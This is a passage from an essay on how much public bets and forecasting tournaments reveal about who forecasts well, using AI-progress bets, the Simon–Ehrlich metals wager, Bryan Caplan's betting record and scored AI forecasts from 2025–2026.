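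The statement does show where a bet would be possible. The three "AI 2027" authors who signed gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. A bet with a deadline of 2035 would separate the two sides quite well, but they would have to wait nine years for the answer. They would also have to agree on how to recognise strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor think that whether an AI qualifies depends partly on the world it works in, so a laboratory couldn't demonstrate strong AGI on its own.

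They did accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if strong AGI arrives and people put it to use within a decade. Christiano similarly said how much Olympiad gold would change his view, but he gave numbers.

Opponents can also agree on a prediction that turns out to be wrong. The statement predicts that in early 2029 AI won't be able to discover new science independently. That already looks too cautious, at least if mathematics counts, because an OpenAI model solved more than 200 open problems in October 2026. A bet between the two groups would never have tested this prediction because both agreed with it, so someone outside them would have had to bet against it.

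The two sides agree about the near future but still disagree on the larger question. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls the biggest disagreement "paradigmatic". The group expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and thinks this will overturn most claims about what AI can't do. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that it is hard to understand one worldview when you are committed to another.

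Others have looked for common goals instead of predictions. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, March 2026) proposes two conditions for humanity to benefit from AI. People must keep real control over their lives alongside it, and countries must have security arrangements stable enough to make that possible. Nobody could settle a bet on these conditions as they stand, but people with very different forecasts could still work towards them. Mira and Leo might find that more useful than negotiating a $5 bet.

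### What a failed search is good for

Failing to find a bet is still informative. If Mira and Leo compare their probabilities and find them almost equal, they learn that events over the next three years won't settle their argument. They can then stop treating every new model as proof that one of them was right. They may also discover, as the signers of the joint statement did, that they want governments to do many of the same things in the meantime.

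The search also shows which popular arguments have little bearing on the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues expected faster American growth to matter more than it did. The median participant in each group said that growth averaging 4% a year until 2030 wouldn't change their estimate of the risk. People who argue about AI and growth in order to argue about extinction could first ask each other whether faster growth would change their estimates.

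A search for a bet may also fail because one side won't commit to a forecast. From outside, this can look the same as having no near-term disagreement, but asking both sides for written probabilities tells the two apart. In one online exchange, a reader challenged a blogger who had put 60% odds on growth like that in "AI 2027". The blogger offered to bet that American output would grow by more than 10% in at least one of the next 15 years. The reader replied that this was a remarkably timid bet for someone with such dramatic expectations. When pressed, the blogger put the chance of 10% growth by 2029 below 50%. They didn't agree on a bet, but the exchange made the blogger's forecast much clearer.

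## How much should one settled bet change anyone's mind?

One settled bet should usually change people's minds only slightly. It compares two forecasts of a single event, and a good forecaster will lose many bets through bad luck. A long betting record or a forecasting tournament provides more evidence, but mostly about the kinds of question it covers. In tournaments and surveys about AI, people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects expected much slower progress than occurred.

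### How much evidence to expect

Bettors can work out before the result how much evidence a bet will provide on average. Suppose the true chance of an event is *p* and a rival forecaster says *q*. The expected evidence against the rival, in bits, is

*p* × log₂(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) × log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

In the Olympiad bet, Yudkowsky said 16% and Christiano said 8%. If 16% was right, Yudkowsky had a 16% chance of gaining one bit of evidence and an 84% chance of losing 0.13 bits, for an expected gain of about 0.05 bits. Evidence from independent bets adds up, so he would have needed about 67 bets like this one to expect 10-to-1 evidence in his favor, which is 3.3 bits.

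| Correct probability | Rival's probability | Expected evidence | Bets needed to expect 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 0.03 bits | 113 |
| 16% | 8% | 0.05 bits | 67 |
| 25% | 4% | 0.39 bits | 9 |
| 80% | 20% | 1.2 bits | 3 |
| 17% | 91% | 2.2 bits | 2 |

The third row uses the probabilities that Remmelt and his opponent gave for a crash in the AI market, and assumes that Remmelt's was right. The last row compares the Metaculus forecasters' estimate of Brundage's chance of beating Marcus with the 91% he needed to break even. Bettors who want to learn something should look for events like these, on which their probabilities differ widely. Two people who give an event a 50% and a 40% chance can both expect to profit from a bet on it, but they will learn almost nothing from the result.

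Even if Yudkowsky's 16% was exactly right, he had an 84% chance of losing the bet, so someone who only counted wins would usually have picked the worse forecaster. Even after 67 such bets, the combined evidence would still have a 14% chance of favoring the worse forecaster.

What someone should conclude from the result also depends on what they believed before. Someone who trusted both men equally should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, but someone who trusted Christiano ten times as much as Yudkowsky should still trust Christiano five times as much.

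### Why real bets provide less

These calculations assume that each probability is a considered opinion. Christiano's first figure for gold was 4%. He doubled it to 8% after going through ten old exam papers, and it was still half of Yudkowsky's. If he had skipped the exam papers and published 4%, the same medal would have counted for two bits in Yudkowsky's favor instead of one.

A person's guess also may not follow from their theory. Neither Christiano's account of smooth progress nor Yudkowsky's account of sudden jumps implied the probabilities they gave, 8% and 16% respectively. The reader who wanted to multiply Yudkowsky's weight by only 1.05 was allowing for this. That factor is 0.07 bits, and it would move someone who trusted both men equally from 50% to 51% in Yudkowsky's favor.

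The medal may still have been good evidence about how soon powerful AI will arrive, even if it was poor evidence about which of the two men to believe. Christiano had said that gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. That would double the odds, so it is also one bit of evidence.

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano wished for "a bigger portfolio of bets". Extra bets add less evidence if their outcomes share a cause. Suppose someone wins three bets in which he said 80% and his rival said 20%. If the events were independent, the three wins favour him by 64 to 1. If they were three benchmarks that always rise together, the wins count as one, and the ratio is 4 to 1. Many AI bets overlap in this way. Olympiad gold settled Christiano's bet and was also one of the seven milestones in Barnett and Besiroglu's, so the two bets are not fully independent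 evidence against the sceptics.

### Simon and Ehrlich's metals

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich made what is probably the best-known bet between two worldviews. Ehrlich, who had written *The Population Bomb*, expected a growing population to use up the planet's resources and drive up prices. Simon expected human ingenuity to overcome the shortages. Under the terms reported by Marketplace (2025), Ehrlich would win if the inflation-adjusted price of copper, chrome, nickel, tin and tungsten was higher in September 1990 than in September 1980, and Simon would win if it was lower.

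Simon let Ehrlich choose the metals. According to Human Progress' *Update on the Five Metals from the Simon–Ehrlich Bet*, their average real price fell by 36% although the world's population grew by 850 million, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. Textbooks and newspaper columns have since retold the story, often as proof that scarcity isn't a serious problem.

Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, checked what would have happened with other start dates. Using prices from 1900 to 2007, they tracked a basket with equal money in each of the same five metals over every possible ten-year period. Ehrlich would have won 61% of the 98 periods, with an average real return of 10.5%. He would also have won 59% of the 25-year periods. The decade he bet on was one of the 15 worst for him.

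These figures don't show that Ehrlich was right, either. The 98 ten-year periods overlap and contain fewer than 11 separate decades. An earlier study cited by Kiel and colleagues divided the century into ten decades and found that Simon would have won five of them by large margins, as well as a bet on the whole century. A 2024 study by Hannah Ritchie, described in Econlib's *A Longer-Term Simon-Ehrlich Bet*, also found that the winner changed from decade to decade, and Simon had always admitted that he could lose.

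Metal prices depend on recessions, cartels, wars and speculation as well as on how much metal is left. Ehrlich would have won the bet in most ten-year periods of a century that didn't end in the shortages he feared, so a win for him in 1990 wouldn't have shown that shortages were coming. Simon's win was similarly weak evidence. Suppose Simon had a 39% chance of winning if his theory was right, which is the share of ten-year periods he would have won, and a 20% chance (an invented figure) if Ehrlich's was right. His win would then favour his theory by about 2 to 1, or one bit of evidence.

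The choice of dates matters even over very long periods. Kirchner's *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* uses a price series that leaves out tungsten. After inflation, copper cost more in 2024 than in 1980 but less than in 1900. Nickel cost less in 2024 than in either year, so both comparisons favour Simon. A broader basket would have depended less on the price of any one metal. An index of 42 commodities was lower in 2024 than in 1980.

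Ehrlich and Simon never agreed on terms for a rematch, so their bet produced only one result. David Levy's chess bet had three rounds. He beat the programs in 1978 and 1984 but lost to one in 1989, so the first result alone was a poor guide to where computer chess was going.

### Caplan's winning streak

Bryan Caplan has a much larger sample. He had won 9 public bets and lost none by April 2016. His wins reached 14 by June 2017 and 20 by January 2020, when he won his bet on the European Union by a month. The statistician Andrew Gelman discussed the record in *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment* when it stood at 23 out of 23. Caplan had won 24 by the time he bet on his economics exams in January 2023.

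In *What a Bet Shows*, Caplan (2017) explains why he trusts records more than single bets. Someone who loses after offering 1,000-to-1 odds may have been foolish only about the odds. He compares one bet to a tennis match, which the weaker player may win by luck, and a betting record to a tennis ranking. He argues that nobody has time to listen to every pundit, so people need rankings to decide whom to ignore, and should first ignore those who refuse to bet. When he reached 21 wins, Caplan called a consistent record "almost all signal".

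Gelman's readers replied that Caplan picks easy bets. Caplan (2016) lists a $50 bet at even odds that Ted Cruz would not win the Republican nomination, made when Cruz had many rivals and Donald Trump was the front runner. One reader pointed out that Caplan has never said how many bets he turned down. Another thought people accept bad bets from him because they can easily afford to lose $20 or $100.

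The streak is more impressive the less likely he was to win each bet. If each bet was a coin toss, the chance of 23 straight wins was one in 8.4 million. But the economist Scott Sumner, who went through the first 20 for Econlib, would have taken the same side in most of them and expected to win about 16, or 80%. At that rate, the chance of 23 straight wins is one in 170. At 90% a bet it is one in 11, and at 97% it is about even.

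Sumner was still impressed, because some of the bets were hard. In 2008 Caplan bet that petrol prices would fall sharply over ten years, and Sumner thought Caplan might have lost without the boom in fracking. Opponents who accepted even odds were claiming at least a 50% chance of winning, and 23 straight losses are overwhelming evidence that they were wrong. But suppose Caplan gave himself a 90% chance of winning each bet and Sumner gave him 80%. The streak then favours Caplan over Sumner by only 15 to 1, or 3.9 bits. It provides no evidence that Caplan is a better forecaster than a bystander who would also have said 90%.

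Caplan's Bettor's Oath partly answers the charge that he picks easy targets. It requires him to bet on his own public statements or withdraw them, so other people can choose the subject too. Gelman thought that knowing which bets to take was a form of good judgement. Yudkowsky, who had bet against Caplan on the end of the world a few months earlier, warned critics commenting on *What a Bet Shows* against being too clever: "Bryan wins a lot of bets. It means something important."

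It is less clear what Caplan's streak means for AI. In *Why I Win* (2016), he explained that he starts from long-run averages, treats the latest news as a distraction, and looks for people who say "This time it's different." The streak shows that this works well for elections, unemployment and petrol prices, though one reader objected that 14 wins on one subject would be more impressive than one win on each of 14 subjects. But a method can win dozens of bets against false alarms and still fail when something really is different. Caplan used the same method when he bet that AI wouldn't get As on his exams, and within three months he thought he would probably lose.

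Caplan will probably lose a climate bet too. In 2014 the economist Yoram Bauman bet him that the average global temperature in 2015–2029 would be more than 0.05°C above the average for 2000–2014. Bauman's *2026 update on my global warming traffic light bet* (2026) reports that the first 11 years averaged about 0.38°C warmer than 2000–2014. For Caplan to win, the remaining four years would have to average about 1.24°C colder than those 11.

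This loss is less damaging than it looks, because Caplan got 3-to-1 odds. He risked $333 to win $1,000, so he needed only a 25% chance of winning. Someone who correctly put his chance at 30% should have taken the bet, even though he would lose 70% of the time. But even 25% was a high estimate, because climate scientists were projecting about 0.2°C of warming per decade, which over 15 years is six times Caplan's margin. One reader of Bet On It was disappointed less by the forecast than by Caplan's belief that he had been right in spirit, which his own oath forbids.

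Caplan (2020) expected his winning streak to end: "Will I lose eventually? Almost surely, because I'm going to keep betting." A record of 24 wins and two losses would still be excellent. It might even be more informative than a perfect record, because readers could see where his judgement fails.

### Tournaments

In a tournament, the organisers choose the questions and everyone answers the same ones, so nobody can build a record by challenging only the most reckless pundits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament of 172 questions, superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well on the first 38 to be settled, but not on the AI questions. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to what happened.

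| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Likelihood ratio for experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Score on MATH, competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice exams | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |

The ratios multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, or six bits. That figure assumes the four results are independent, but they all reflect the rapid improvement of language models. If they were really one event, the ratio would be closer to 3 to 1.

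Christiano lost to Yudkowsky, but his 8% for Olympiad gold was close to the tournament experts' figure and 3.5 times the superforecasters'. The medal put him one bit behind Yudkowsky, and it would have put him 1.8 bits ahead of the superforecasters if he had bet against them. A bet between two people shows only which of them did better, and both may have done better than almost everyone else.

The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable energy to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon would be captured, and the experts overestimated it more. The experts were more optimistic about new technology in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate.

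Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A tournament can therefore make people who expect little change look more skilled than they are, and so can a list of bets against pundits who predict dramatic change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it didn't beat the rule that continued the trend.

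The institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose views on human extinction to trust, but it found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and those views. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried about AI as the rest, so even 38 settled questions did little to resolve the disagreement about extinction.

### Scoring AI forecasts in 2026

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the forecasts of 421 survey respondents, most of whom worked on or studied AI and expected it to advance quickly. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

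| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
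| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted most of the benchmarks well but expected only about half the actual AI revenue. Ajeya Cotra, who had tried to find a bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky in 2021, came third but still wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had been "much too bearish about AI revenue". The people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later, so a year of results on benchmarks and revenue gave outsiders little reason to prefer either group's timeline.

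A forecast's grade can also depend on which version of the forecast is used. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compares the group's AI 2027 scenario with actual progress in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as the group's model predicted, but only 0.66 times as fast as in its published graph, which contained an error. The group would have lost a bet on the graph even though its model was nearly right.

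Forecasts made in 2026 went out of date even faster. Between April 20 and May 11, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict METR's year-end measure of the length of software task that AI can complete with 80% success. Length here means the time a human expert would need. The best model at the time managed 1.5 hours. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts predicted 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR measured an Anthropic model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

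The superforecasters seem to have learned from their mistakes. Since the summer of 2025, they had raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had. They now expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected. In 2022 they had expected slower progress than the experts, so anyone who uses the tournament's results to correct the superforecasters' new forecasts for excessive caution could overcorrect.

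In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) looked back in October at how well several groups had forecast AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Todd, who had been accused of believing company hype, found that he had underestimated it too. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. He suggests that anyone who heard them predict something within six months and assumed it would take six to 18 months would have done well.

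This doesn't show that company heads are the best forecasters. They have reasons to predict fast progress whether or not they expect it, and a period of fast progress makes them look wise, as a decade of falling metal prices did for Simon. The case for expecting faster progress is still stronger than Simon's was, because the same error appeared in forecasts from 2021, 2022, 2025 and 2026. Those periods aren't fully independent, but together they are better evidence than any one bet.

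AI may soon make bets easier to interpret. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary tournament questions. A forecast from a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. If two people asked such an AI system for its probability before they bet, outsiders could compare both of them with an informed bystander. Sumner had to make that comparison for Caplan from memory. The system's forecast would be less useful for a bet on what happens if a particular law passes, because researchers are still finding out how well these systems handle conditional questions.
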